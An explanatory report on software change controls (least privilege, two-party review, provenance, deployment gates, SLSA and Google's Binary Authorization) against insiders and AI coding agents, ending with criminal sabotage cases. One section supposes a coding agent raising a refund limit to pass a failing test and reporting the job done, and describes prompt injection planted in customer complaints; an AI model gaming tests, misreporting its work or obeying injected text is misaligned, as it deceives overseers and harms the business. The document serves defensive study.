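# Controls against harmful code changes by insiders and AI coding tools: access limits, review and deployment gates

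## How a code change reaches production, and who can misuse the route

Organisations that write software usually let many people change it, but try to prevent any one of them from doing serious harm alone. An online shop, for example, may have hundreds of engineers who can propose changes to the code that takes payments. The stakes are highest in production, the live systems that serve real users. The controls between an engineer and production are limits on access, approval by a second person, automatic checks and gradual release.

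These controls address the risk from insiders, people with legitimate access to an organisation's code or systems. An outsider using a stolen employee account poses the same risk, because the account carries the employee's permissions. So does a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands by itself, usually with permissions an engineer gave it.

### One line of code, from laptop to live system

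In an invented example, a shop lets its customer-service clerks refund up to 50 dollars without asking a manager, and now wants to raise the limit to 75. An engineer has to change one number in one file.

She writes the change on her own laptop, where nothing she types affects a customer. The control at this point is least privilege, which means each person, program or AI tool gets only the access its task needs. Her account lets her read the refund code and propose changes to it, but not log in to the production database and edit the limit there. A coding agent working on this one file needs even less access, so it should not inherit all of hers.

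She then uploads the change to a source repository, the shared store that holds the code and its history. Each saved version has its own identifier. The control at this step is a reliable record of changes. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public standard for protecting software on its way to users, lists what this requires: people sign in under their own identities, the repository logs who changed what and when, and nobody can quietly rewrite the history. This prevents anonymous changes if the repository itself is secure. In one case listed in SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, an attacker broke into the server that held the code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

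So far her upload is only a proposal. The shop builds its releases from a protected main version of the code, and her change enters that version only after two-party review, which requires two trusted people, normally the author and one reviewer, to agree to a change so that no single person can alter the product. A colleague sees the old line beside the new one and approves the change or asks a question. Under SLSA's rules the approval covers only the final version, so if she edits the file afterwards, her colleague has to look again. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues on securing this route, adds that review must be mandatory and that the reviewer has to understand the change, or review turns into rubber-stamping.

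Programs also check the change. Automated tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Automated policy checks block or flag a change that breaks a written rule or looks suspicious. For example, the shop might have a rule that no clerk's refund limit may exceed 500 dollars. A rule catches only the problems that someone thought to write down. Automated checks apply to every change without extra effort. That is roughly why SLSA favours automation, because an organisation with thousands of software packages cannot count on every team to do the right thing.

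The next step is the build, which turns source code into a program that machines can run. In a well-run organization this happens in the pipeline, the automated chain that tests, builds and releases code after an engineer submits it. Spradlin and colleagues describe engineers building production programs on their own workstations instead. An engineer who does this may build from the wrong version or include edits that nobody reviewed, and an intruder on the machine can replace the finished program. The control at this step is provenance, a signed record of which source code and which build process produced a piece of software. It guards against the kind of attack that hit Webmin, a server administration tool, when someone made its build system use files that did not match the repository. The signing key also needs protection, because builds often run commands that ordinary engineers wrote,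 and if those commands can reach the key, their author can forge the record.

The finished program must now pass a deployment gate, a check required before software can run in production. The gate examines the software and not only who started the release, because that person may be mistaken or malicious. It checks that the provenance has a genuine signature, belongs to this exact file and satisfies the policy, for instance by showing that the source passed review and the official pipeline did the build. Google runs a gate of this kind on its own systems. Every release has to go through the gate. Spradlin and colleagues point out that all the earlier controls have limited effect if an attacker can deploy directly to production.

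During an incident, waiting for the gate can do more damage than skipping it. If refunds stop working at three in the morning, the engineer on call may need an emergency override, which is a permitted and logged way to skip a control. An attacker could use the override too, so Spradlin and colleagues want every override to raise an alarm and get a quick audit. They also want overrides to be rare, because nobody could pick out a malicious one among hundreds.

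With staged deployment, the shop releases an approved change to a small share of machines or users first, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. For example, one call centre might get the new limit on Monday and the others on Thursday.

After deployment, the shop monitors error counts and total refunds, and restores the previous version if either jumps. It should also keep comparing what is running with what the policy allows, since the policy may have changed, someone may have used an override, or the gate may have let software through while its checking service was down. Auditors call these detective controls, and call those that stop harm beforehand preventive controls. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), emphasizes prevention. For software, that emphasis makes sense where the harm is permanent,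 as with a leaked customer database, but less so for a refund limit that the shop can lower again in minutes.

A change to a setting often reaches production by a shorter route than a change to code. If the shop keeps its refund limit in a settings file instead of in the code, many of these steps may not apply, although changing the limit has the same effect on customers. Auditors' definition of a change includes settings; ISACA's *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* lists configurations and access rules among the things that change management covers. But in practice, Spradlin and colleagues observe, engineers who would never build a production program from a private copy of the code might deploy an unreviewed setting without hesitation. They recommend putting settings through the same review and tests as code, though they concede that this is not possible for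 all settings.

The rule that requires a reviewer is itself a setting in the pipeline. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, recommends that few people be able to change such rules, that a second administrator approve any change, and that every change trigger an alert to all administrators.

### Five ways to get the wrong number

Suppose the engineer's line reads 7,500 instead of 75 when it reaches the repository. This could have happened in at least five ways, and the text alone does not show which.

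A malicious employee may have raised the limit because a friend at the service desk plans to issue the refunds. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a 2024 draft, identifies disgruntled and former employees as a distinct risk because they may have a motive and know the systems better than any outsider. A malicious employee might also leave a backdoor, hidden code that gives someone who knows about it access or powers they should not have.

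An attacker who steals an engineer's account can submit the same line of code under her name without her knowing. The attacker has her permissions but probably doesn't know the code as well as she does.

An honest mistake needs no villain. She thought the system counted in cents.

A coding agent can misjudge its task even when nobody is attacking the system. For example, an engineer might ask it to make a failing refund test pass, and the agent might raise the refund limit until the test passes, then report the job as done.

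In the last case, an attacker steers an AI agent through text it reads. The agent is searching customer complaints for the cause of a bug, and in one of them the attacker has included a request for a higher limit, meant for the agent rather than the staff. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and does not reliably keep the two apart. The attacker doesn't need an account at the shop, as long as they can get text to an agent that has one.

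Spradlin and colleagues deliberately treat an engineer who makes a mistake the same as an attacker using her account. This is right for controls that act on the change itself. The 500-dollar rule blocks 7,500 in all five histories. An account without permission to touch production is blocked whether the person using it is angry, careless or an impostor, and so is unreviewed code at a deployment gate that refuses it.

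Other controls depend heavily on who or what is behind the change. Training and "are you sure?" messages mainly help people who make honest mistakes, like the engineer who confused dollars with cents. A stronger login hinders the thief but not the employee, who logs in with her own account. Logs deter people who expect to lose their job or be taken to court if caught, which includes most employees and some thieves, but they don't deter software. Telling an agent in writing to stay out of production works only as long as the agent follows the instruction, whereas removing its permission works even if it doesn't.

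Spradlin and colleagues expect code review and testing together to significantly reduce the chance that an engineer introduces a vulnerability by accident. They make a weaker claim about deliberate vulnerabilities, which review makes harder to introduce and more likely to be discovered, because the attacker has to write something that a colleague will accept. Review offers no protection if that colleague is helping the attacker, or if an outsider controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts. Staged deployment has a similar weakness. It reveals a crash within minutes, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet, because the software appears to work normally.

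If a coding agent writes a change and only the engineer who started the agent approves it, the change has not had two-party review under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human. The standard does let organisations grant standing exceptions to a "trusted robot", automation whose identity and code no one person can influence alone. Its example is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses. A coding agent fits this category poorly because, although its code may be well guarded, its behaviour also depends on the text it reads, which a stranger may have written.

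### Where the rules come from

Least privilege goes back to the first shared computers. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer set out five design principles in a 1974 article, based on his experience with one such system, Multics, and expanded the article with Michael Schroeder the following year. The expanded version, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, argued that every program and every user should have the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also reduces the number of programs that need an audit when someone misuses a privilege.

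The same paper has a principle that resembles two-party review. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the point to Roger Needham and gave bank safe-deposit boxes as an example.

Accountants had long worked this way. Under separation of duties, the clerk who approves a payment does not also make it or record it, so stealing takes two people. Computer departments had adopted the idea well before 2002, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, but the Act added legal pressure to follow it. Section 404, as quoted in ISACA's *Law and Best Practice for a Sarbanes-Oxley Systems Review*, makes management responsible for "an adequate internal control structure" over financial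 reporting and requires a yearly assessment of whether it is effective.

Programs produce the figures in a company's accounts, so a person who can alter the program can alter the figures without touching the books. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* tells auditors to consider the risk of unauthorised changes to programs, and the risk that IT staff gain more access than their duties need and so break down the separation of duties. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Seven Strategies for Compliance Change Management* (2007) quoted Gary Baker of the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche in Canada, who said his firm often found developers with access to production. He gave no count, so "often" is one practitioner's impression.

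Companies also have a financial reason to comply, because sound control over program changes can reduce the next year's audit work. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing these controls, allows an auditor to rely on an earlier test of an automated control after finding that control over program changes is sound and that the automated control has not changed since the test.

Traditionally, developers wrote software and a separate operations team installed it. Pipelines have blurred that separation. Sathyanarayanan, an auditor, does not think one engineer having privileged access to both the repository and production is always a warning sign, but at minimum he wants more than one person to know about every change that goes live. In practice, the separation is now mostly between a change's author and its reviewer.

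### Three ways to judge a control

Incident records are the most vivid evidence. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used his repository access to add a change that sent other people's money to himself. SLSA says two-person review "could have caught" it, which is plausible, but this is a guess from people who promote such review. An incident proves that a harm is possible and can show which control was missing, but it cannot show how often that control works. Changes that a reviewer stopped seldom make the news, some harmful changes have presumably never come to light, and the published account often comes from the organisation that made the error.

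In controlled experiments, researchers mix harmful changes with harmless ones and measure a check's detection rate, the share of harmful changes it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless changes it flags by mistake. To judge the check, a company needs both rates and also needs to know how rare harmful changes are. If a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, an experiment with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless changes will produce 4,550 alarms, about 99% of them correct. In a company where 10 changes in 10,000 are harmful, the same check will produce about 109 alarms, only 9 of them correct. Engineers who see eleven false alarms for every real one may well stop reading the alarms.

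Experiments also have weaknesses that are harder to quantify. Researchers invent the harmful changes, and a real attacker may be more patient or differ in other ways. Reviewers who know they are being tested also look harder than they would in routine reviews.

Auditors check whether the organisation enforced the control. PCAOB distinguishes two kinds of deficiency. In a deficiency of design, the control is missing or would not work even if everyone followed it. In a deficiency of operation, the control is well designed, but people do not carry it out or the person who does lacks the authority or competence. If the shop has no rule about reviewers, the deficiency is one of design; if it has a rule that staff ignore, the deficiency is one of operation.

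The quality of an audit depends on what the auditor examines. PCAOB ranks the methods from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking alone does not provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works. For software, Sathyanarayanan warns that a sample of change requests from the ticketing system may not be enough, because the auditor needs a complete list of what reached production. A list of users on a single day has a similar gap, since it leaves out anyone who had access only at other times. SLSA requires protections to be continuous, so if an organisation switches one off and on again, its claim to have that protection restarts from the next version.

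A clean audit is still limited evidence that a control works. PCAOB states that auditors cannot infer this from finding no errors in the accounts and have to test the control directly. Even with a direct test, the auditor of the invented shop could establish that a second person approved every change last year, but not whether the approvers would have noticed the 7,500.

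## Google's deployment check and the public standard that grew from it

Google's internal deployment gate, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks each program before it starts and normally blocks any whose code skipped review. Borg is the system that distributes Google's software across its machines. It runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, each made up of a program and its settings. Google describes the gate in a paper last updated in May 2024 and has built the gate's main ideas into SLSA, a public standard.

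The gate is meant to stop anyone with an employee's account from accessing users' data on their own, either directly or through a program they write.

### From an approved change to a running job

Most of Google's source code is in one repository, which gives Google a single place to enforce its rules for code changes. At least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and the owners of the affected system must agree to it.

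The build system then turns the source into a program in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds. It also signs the provenance, which lists the sources, outside components, build settings and a cryptographic hash of each output file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

For the invented shop's refund program, the provenance would identify the exact version of the source that contains the 75, the libraries and compiler used in the build, and the fingerprint of the finished program. Spradlin and colleagues require only the signature and the list of outputs, but also recommend recording the inputs, the build command and the environment. The command matters because compiler options can change what a program does without any change to the source. If the person who starts a build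 can choose those options, the gate has to check them as well.

SLSA grades build systems because provenance is only as trustworthy as the system that signs it. At build level 1, provenance exists and helps catch mistakes such as building from the wrong version, but it is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted service signs the provenance. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the commands engineers write. Google describes similar protections in its own build system.

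Google also had trouble with how it stored provenance. It first used a database, and the gate looked up each file there by its hash. Many different builds had produced an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database held millions of records for that one hash. Spradlin and colleagues report that such lookups took several orders of magnitude longer than their 100-millisecond target. Some uploads to the database also failed silently, and the gate then rejected programs for reasons their owners could not see. Engineers who meet unexplained rejections have a good argument for an exemption. Spradlin and colleagues now advise attaching the provenance to the program itself.

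After the build, Google packages the program in a container, a sealed bundle of the program and the files it needs. Engineers are not supposed to edit a container in place. To change anything, they build a new one, which has to go through the gate again.

Each job runs under a service identity. For example, the refund program would run as "refunds", and the payments database would accept requests from "refunds" but not from "newsletter". Only the employees responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity. When Borg starts a job, it issues cryptographic credentials that let the job prove its identity to other services.

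Just before that last step, Borg's central controller checks with Binary Authorization whether the job satisfies the policy for the identity it requests. If it doesn't, the job gets no credentials and does not start, even if the person making the request has permission to deploy the service. SLSA gives a reason not to rely on that person's permissions. In theory, a company could set up its access lists so that only the official pipeline can deploy to production, but such lists are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and people nearly always end up on them.

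### The default policy

Every service on Borg must have a policy, and Google's default policy has three requirements. The code must be auditable, meaning that someone can trace the container to human-readable source. The code must be submitted, meaning that it was built from a specified location in the official repository. The configuration must also be submitted, so nobody can change the settings at deployment without a review.

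Google writes that submission "generally implies" a code review, so the deployment check relies on the repository to enforce review beforehand. If the repository let an unreviewed change through, the default policy as Google describes it would accept a program built from it.

The policy is attached to the identity a program runs under, so the same code can run under strict rules when it handles customer records and loose ones in a test.

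Changing a policy is itself a code change that needs review. Otherwise, an engineer could add a private copy of the code to the list of permitted sources and then deploy it in full compliance with the policy. An older version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* similarly states that anyone who checks software against recorded expectations should require some form of authorisation, such as two-party review, to change them.

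### One engineer, acting alone

Suppose an engineer helps run a service that stores people's home addresses. To find a former partner, he writes a few lines of code that copy one record to a place where he can read it. His job includes deploying this service, so a control that checked only his permissions would let him deploy the change.

He builds the program from his own unreviewed copy of the code. The build system runs the build and signs accurate provenance, which shows that the source was never submitted. When he tries to start the job under the service's identity, the gate blocks it. He also leaves evidence, because Google keeps the source of such builds for at least 18 months even if nobody submits it.

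The insider can't submit the change, or alter the service's settings or policy, without showing a colleague. He could run the program under a test identity with looser rules, but that identity has no access to the addresses.

The emergency override is the one remaining way around the check that doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Google allows it partly because the check might fail and block every deployment. An engineer who uses it has to write a justification. Binary Authorization then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

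That gives a thief who wants to keep his job a reason not to use the override, but it doesn't stop him from using it. He could copy a single address before anyone reads the alert. If a change does its harm over weeks, such as by slowly diverting refunds, the alert would probably come early enough to prevent most of the loss.

The gate can't stop a harmful change if a colleague knowingly approves it. It also governs only what jobs may do, so it doesn't stop an employee who can open the database by hand. Google uses other access controls for that.

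### Exemptions, and no incident figures

After jobs start, Binary Authorization checks them at least once a day against the latest version of their policies and looks for any that started under an override. If a job breaks the rules, the system notifies the service's owners, who are expected to deal with it. Google's paper describes no automatic shutdown at this point, so the speed of the response depends on the owners.

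If a service has no access to sensitive data or has an approved exception, its policy may require only that the code be auditable, or may turn the gate off. In rare cases, a service with adequate justification can opt out of the check at deployment, but the later monitoring still applies.

Google admits that human review before deployment is poorly suited to some work, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. It has "alternative controls" for this work but does not describe them. The exemption is understandable, since a researcher may change an experiment many times a day. But machine-learning code often handles large amounts of data, and outsiders can't judge how much protection remains without knowing what those controls are.

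Code from outside the company is another gap. When Google imports a change to open-source software, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But it often does not have the same review controls for every change the outside developers made. A finished program's provenance can therefore be accurate even if it lists a component that no Google engineer has read.

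The paper gives no figures for incidents before or after Google introduced the gate, so it cannot show that the gate reduced them. It also does not report how many deployments the gate blocked, how many of those were honest mistakes, or how often engineers used the override. The override count would be especially useful, because overrides are easy to audit only if they are rare. The most concrete benefit Google reports is that automating Sarbanes-Oxley Act checks that staff used to perform by hand let the compliance team cover more services.

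It is still reasonable to think the gate works against the engineer in the example, because his program cannot read the addresses without credentials. This argument is based on the system's design rather than on statistics. It is unknown how many such engineers there were or how many would have found another way.

Other organisations would find the gate harder to adopt, because most Google teams already used the same repository, review process, build system and deployment system. Even so, Google began with volunteer teams before making the gate mandatory, and says that success depended most on finding someone in each product group to drive the change. Spradlin and colleagues think the more advanced parts, such as policies based on provenance, may not make sense for a small organisation with little risk from insiders.

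### Two-party review becomes the top level of SLSA

Google could require code review internally, but SLSA, the public standard, needed agreement among companies and volunteers. Its first draft covered source code as well as builds. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, and they did not return until version 1.2, released in November 2025.

In a post on a working session that April, SLSA (2025) called two-party review controversial and explained that contributors had put it off because they could not agree on including it. Large companies tend to adopt it early, but a volunteer who maintains a small project alone has no second person to ask. As a compromise, the standard requires review only at the highest of its four source levels, so a lone maintainer can reach the other three.

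At source level 1, the project keeps its code in a version control system, which gives every saved version an identity. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, along with signed records of who made each change and when. At level 3, the organisation also enforces its own rules by technical means, for example by refusing any change that fails its tests. Level 4 adds two-party review. The system that hosts the code issues a signed statement of the level for each version, so customers don't have to rely on the project's own claims.

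The specification's list of the labels that may appear in such a statement stops at level 3, although the levels go up to 4. The list seems to have been written before level 4 existed and mistakenly not updated.

### What the two people have to do

Under SLSA's rule, the author counts as one of the two trusted people only if the organisation has authorised them to propose and approve changes. A stranger's fix to an open-source project therefore needs two trusted reviewers.

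The requirement that approval cover the final version of a change was a late addition. An earlier draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* left it out because it seemed to reduce productivity more than it improved security. Version 1.1 still let organisations choose what to do, and one option was to accept the risk. Level 4 now requires approval of the final version, although this still slows teams down. In SLSA's example, a team merges 60 changes an hour, so its main version stays the same for only about a minute, which is too short for anyone to review a change against it. Such teams collect approved changes in a separate version and merge them together. Nobody reviews the combined result before the merge, so the hosting system has to certify that it contains the approved changes and nothing else.

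Approval also applies only to the copy of the code for which reviewers gave it. If two people approve an edit to an experimental copy of the refund program, their approval doesn't cover the same edit to the copy from which the shop builds its releases. SLSA allows an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release version from code that has already passed review.

The organisation must enforce its controls continuously and provide evidence that it does, because an administrator could otherwise suspend the review rule for a single change. Version 1.1 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommended holding administrators to the same controls as everyone else and reviewing changes to those controls, much as Google reviews changes to its policies. Version 1.2 requires the hosting system to be able to prevent and detect such abuse, and suggests two-person approval and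 audit logs for this.

All these conditions concern who approved what, where and when. SLSA specifies much less about the quality of the review. It requires the hosting system to display the change clearly, but only recommends that the review cover at least the code's security-relevant properties. The focus on security is partly meant to keep reviewers from feeling obliged to argue about variable names. The signed record is the same whether a reviewer studied the change for an hour or approved it in two seconds.

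SLSA's list of threats includes a reviewer who is tricked by the author, one who approves without looking, and two trusted people who work together. It marks all three as "not currently addressed". For collusion, it suggests adding more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. The earlier draft describes two trusted persons as a proxy for what the organisation intends. This proxy is good against someone acting alone, but how good it is against concealed harm depends on how well reviewers detect that harm, which needs to be tested in experiments.

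Google's gate inherits the same limit, because an approval does not show that the approver understood the change.

### Robots in the rules

Programs have long made changes to other software, such as updating lists of outside libraries, moving code between repositories and regenerating files that nobody writes by hand. If two people must approve every such change, the work becomes tedious and the reviewers are unlikely to check carefully.

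SLSA's first version of the rule, at what was then its top level, required two-person review even for changes that robots wrote, because an attacker who took over a robot's account could otherwise submit anything. A note beside the rule said this might not be practical and left open whether locked-down robots should have an exception. Version 1.1 kept the rule, dropped the question of an exception, and added that a common solution is to bar robots from contributing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviews when they do.

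The requirements in version 1.2 finally grant the exception, but only for trusted robots. The list of threats in the same version contradicts this. It still requires two-person review of robots' changes, "ignoring the robot", and elsewhere recommends removing exceptions from review rules because people abuse them. An assessor would probably follow the requirements, since the list of threats exists to explain them, but a careful organisation could satisfy both by following the stricter text.

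Because of the exemption, a version may carry the level 4 label even if a robot merged some of its changes alone. To find out whether this happened, a customer would have to look at the more detailed records behind the label, and SLSA leaves their format to each hosting system.

### Could a coding agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA defines a trusted robot as one whose identity and code no single person can influence, and which acts only in "explicitly defined contexts" that the organisation has authorised. Only a human can be a trusted person, so an AI reviewer cannot give either of the two approvals.

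If the invented shop used a coding agent that does whatever its user asks, it could have two people review every change to the agent's program and stop any single employee from using the agent's account for anything else. On a literal reading, the agent might then pass, because the definition mentions the robot's identity and code but not its instructions. An engineer could tell the agent to raise the refund limit to 7,500, and it could merge the change with nobody else involved. Level 4 is meant to prevent this kind of unilateral change, but the engineer would have made it without touching the agent's code.

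So the literal reading can't be the intended one, and SLSA's list of threats supports the stricter reading. The list includes a single actor who controls several accounts, and it notes that someone who controls a robot's account as well as their own can approve their own work. SLSA requires organisations to track people who have review permissions and can also control a privileged robot. At a company where engineers direct coding agents all day, that could mean tracking nearly every engineer.

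Even the approved robots depend on outsiders. Dependabot proposes new versions of libraries that strangers wrote, so those strangers have some influence over what it brings in. The definition therefore protects the robot's own program better than it protects the code the robot brings in. But Dependabot makes one narrow kind of change, so an organisation can specify in advance which files it may touch and what the edit should look like, whereas a general coding agent may edit any file for any reason its user gives.

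The case for treating an agent as a trusted robot would be stronger if the agent were much more restricted. Suppose it runs on a schedule, with fixed instructions that two people have reviewed, and may only correct spelling in help pages. No single employee can redirect it, and an automated policy check can reject any edit outside those pages. Even then, the evidence SLSA suggests for a trusted robot covers only part of the problem. Its example is level 3 build provenance for a robot whose source meets level 4, which would show where the agent's program came from and that two people approved its code. It would show little about how the agent's language model responds to an unusual sentence, because that behaviour comes from training, not from code a reviewer can read. A company that rents its model from a supplier may also be unable to review changes to the model.

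For ordinary use, the safe course is to count only humans. If the agent submits a change under its own account, two trusted people have to review it, and the engineer who instructed the agent can be one of them. If she submits the agent's work under her own account, she counts as the author and needs only one colleague to review it. But the rule doesn't require her to read what she submits, so her colleague may be the first human to look at the code while believing he is the second.

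### NIST and OpenSSF on AI authors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of high-level practices that an organisation can add to its existing development process. Its tasks include storing code according to least privilege, protecting the environments where developers work, and collecting and safeguarding provenance. The framework matters commercially because companies that sell software to the federal government have had to show secure development practices since an executive order of May 2021.

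These tasks set goals and leave the method open. Smith (2025), a developer at the software company SAS Institute, complained in a guest post for SLSA, *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, that they were too vague to act on. He described using SLSA's levels to turn them into concrete steps. For instance, he matched the provenance task to source level 2, and he called two-party review "our gold standard for production code". Some of his matches are generous. He counts source level 1 as covering the task on least privilege, but that level requires only a version control system, which can let every employee change everything.

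The next revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (2025), by Booth, Ogata and colleagues, appeared as a draft on 17 December. In slides about the draft, NIST listed two new practices: continuously improving an organisation's security processes, and making software updates robust and reliable. The second overlaps with staged deployment. Neither is specifically about AI-written code. NIST planned to finish the revision by the end of March 2026, but in May its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final.

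NIST has finalised a companion document on AI. It adds practices for organisations that develop AI models, so it covers how to build a model securely. A shop that uses somebody else's model to edit its refund program needs to know who has to approve the edit, which is a different question.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body that SLSA belongs to, has come closer to answering that question. Its Scorecard program grades the security practices of software projects, and one check, shown in a result from OpenSSF (2026), tests whether a project requires "human code review" before merging. The project in that result, a SLSA tool that generates provenance, scored ten out of ten because reviewers had approved every set of changes. Like level 4, the score shows that reviews happened.

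In April 2026 Stephen Augustus, a member of OpenSSF's governing board, proposed a policy for all the foundation's projects in *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives*. It would let people use AI tools freely but hold them responsible for what they submit. It would prohibit contributions that an AI makes with no human involved by default. A project could permit such an agent, but only for a stated range of actions, under an identifiable account, with a named maintainer in charge and a way to withdraw permission. These conditions partly fill a gap in SLSA's definition of a trusted robot, because they cover what the agent may do as well as who guards its code.

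The draft's disclosure rule also changed. At first, contributors had to declare any use of AI. A revision treated an AI tool more like a text editor and required disclosure only when the AI acted alone, or when the contributor had not meaningfully reviewed its output and could not fully explain it. The second case covers an engineer who submits an agent's code without reading it, though the rule depends on the engineer admitting this.

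Approved robots such as Dependabot would be exempt, as in SLSA. Tracy Ragan, commenting on the proposal, warned that the boundary between automation and autonomy was still moving and that small projects already relied on robots for updates. Augustus's draft later narrowed the wording so that the exemption would not grow as the foundation approved new robots.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether an AI agent may add a sign-off, the line many open-source projects require contributors to include to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Augustus saw little difference between a person typing the command that adds the line and an agent doing it under that person's guidance. Another participant, arewm, objected that if an agent adds the line automatically, it no longer shows that a human was involved, and that AI tools make it easy to skip reviewing the changes entirely. If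 only humans may sign off, maintainers at least have a rule they can enforce when someone breaks it.

The policy had no enforcement mechanism of its own. Augustus preferred to rely on codes of conduct and maintainers' power to reject or reverse contributions. arewm reported that SLSA's contributors were discussing stricter enforcement for their own project. The proposal needed seven approvals from the foundation's technical council and was still open in May.

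## Employees who sabotaged their employers' systems: the Eaton case and others

Google has not said how many employees its gate has stopped, so the best public evidence about insiders who attack their employers comes from criminal cases. Prosecutors have to show who did what and when, and the defence can dispute their account. Neither side has to show which control would have prevented the damage, so the court records contain little information about that.

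### Davis Lu at Eaton

Davis Lu joined Eaton, a multinational power engineering company, as a software developer in November 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of his indictment, *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, describes him as a senior developer working with emerging technology. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. The sabotage began after this change, according to the department's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*.

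On 4 August 2019 Lu's code crashed production servers, and employees could not log in. He had also deleted colleagues' profile files. On 9 September the company told him to hand in his laptop. That day a second piece of his code, which prosecutors called a "kill switch", locked out thousands of users around the world. Lu had written it to activate if the company removed him. Its name contained his initials, and he had named another program after the Japanese word for destruction.

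The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says the company placed Lu on leave that day, but the department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says it terminated him. Both give October as the end of his employment, which fits leave better. In either case, the company set off the damage by cutting off his access, as security guides recommend for departing employees.

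Prosecutors put Eaton's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The indictment's earlier figure of "at least $5,000" is a threshold in the computer crime law, not an estimate of the losses.

Engineers trying to fix the crashes found the code. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports from a court filing that the code was running under Lu's user ID, on a server that only he could access. The same server held the kill switch. Cluley (2025), in *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system*, describes the server as a development server in Kentucky and adds that Lu's account had run the malicious code on production systems. An account alone doesn't prove who was using it, but according to the filing, Lu admitted to investigators on 7 October 2019 that he had created the code.

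Lu nevertheless pleaded not guilty. In March 2025, a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers. His lawyer announced an appeal and said that Lu and his supporters believed in his innocence. Lu also asked for a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had "ambushed" him with key evidence. The judge refused in July after finding that the evidence was not material (Salvatore, 2025, *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial*). On 21 August, almost six years after the lockout, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later.

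Neither the Justice Department's four releases on the case nor the press reports mention a second person approving Lu's code or say that Eaton lacked a review rule. They show that one employee could run code in production from a machine that no colleague could look at. If Eaton required review for its ordinary software, the rule probably did not cover this code.

### Fannie Mae: five days from planting to discovery

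Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contractor at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage finance company, where he worked on Unix servers. He had access to 5,000 of them, according to Federal News Radio's *41 month sentence for former Fannie Mae employee* (2010).

Fannie Mae dismissed an IT contractor on 24 October 2008. According to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in Finextra's *Fannie Mae IT contractor convicted for planting malware bomb*, he was dismissed for mistakenly changing the settings on Unix servers without authorisation. The same day, he planted code that would have spread through Fannie Mae's network on 31 January 2009 and destroyed all its data, including financial and mortgage records.

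A senior engineer found the code on 29 October, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Maryland UNIX Engineer Convicted of Attempting to Destroy Fannie Mae Data*. Investigators traced it to Makwana through computer logs and his laptop. Although the code never ran, a jury convicted him of computer intrusion in 2010, and he was sentenced to 41 months, seven months less than Lu.

An engineer at Fannie Mae found the code 94 days before it was due to run. Staged deployment would not have exposed it, because it would have seemed harmless on every machine until the end of January. The engineer could tell what it was for by reading it. But the published accounts don't describe a routine check that led the engineer to the code, so the discovery may have been luck, and the case is weak evidence that Fannie Mae's controls worked.

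### The Akhter brothers: deletion after dismissal

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had been to prison for hacking after pleading guilty in 2015 to offences that included conspiring to break into State Department systems. Muneeb's sentence was 39 months and Sohaib's was 24.

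According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, on 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's website, which their employer maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database and gave it to him, and someone then used it to get into the complainant's email. The database apparently held passwords in a form that staff could read.

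The company then discovered Sohaib's criminal record, and on 18 February it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting. The dismissal ended their right to use the company's systems, but at least one way in still worked. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information, including software for handling freedom-of-information requests.

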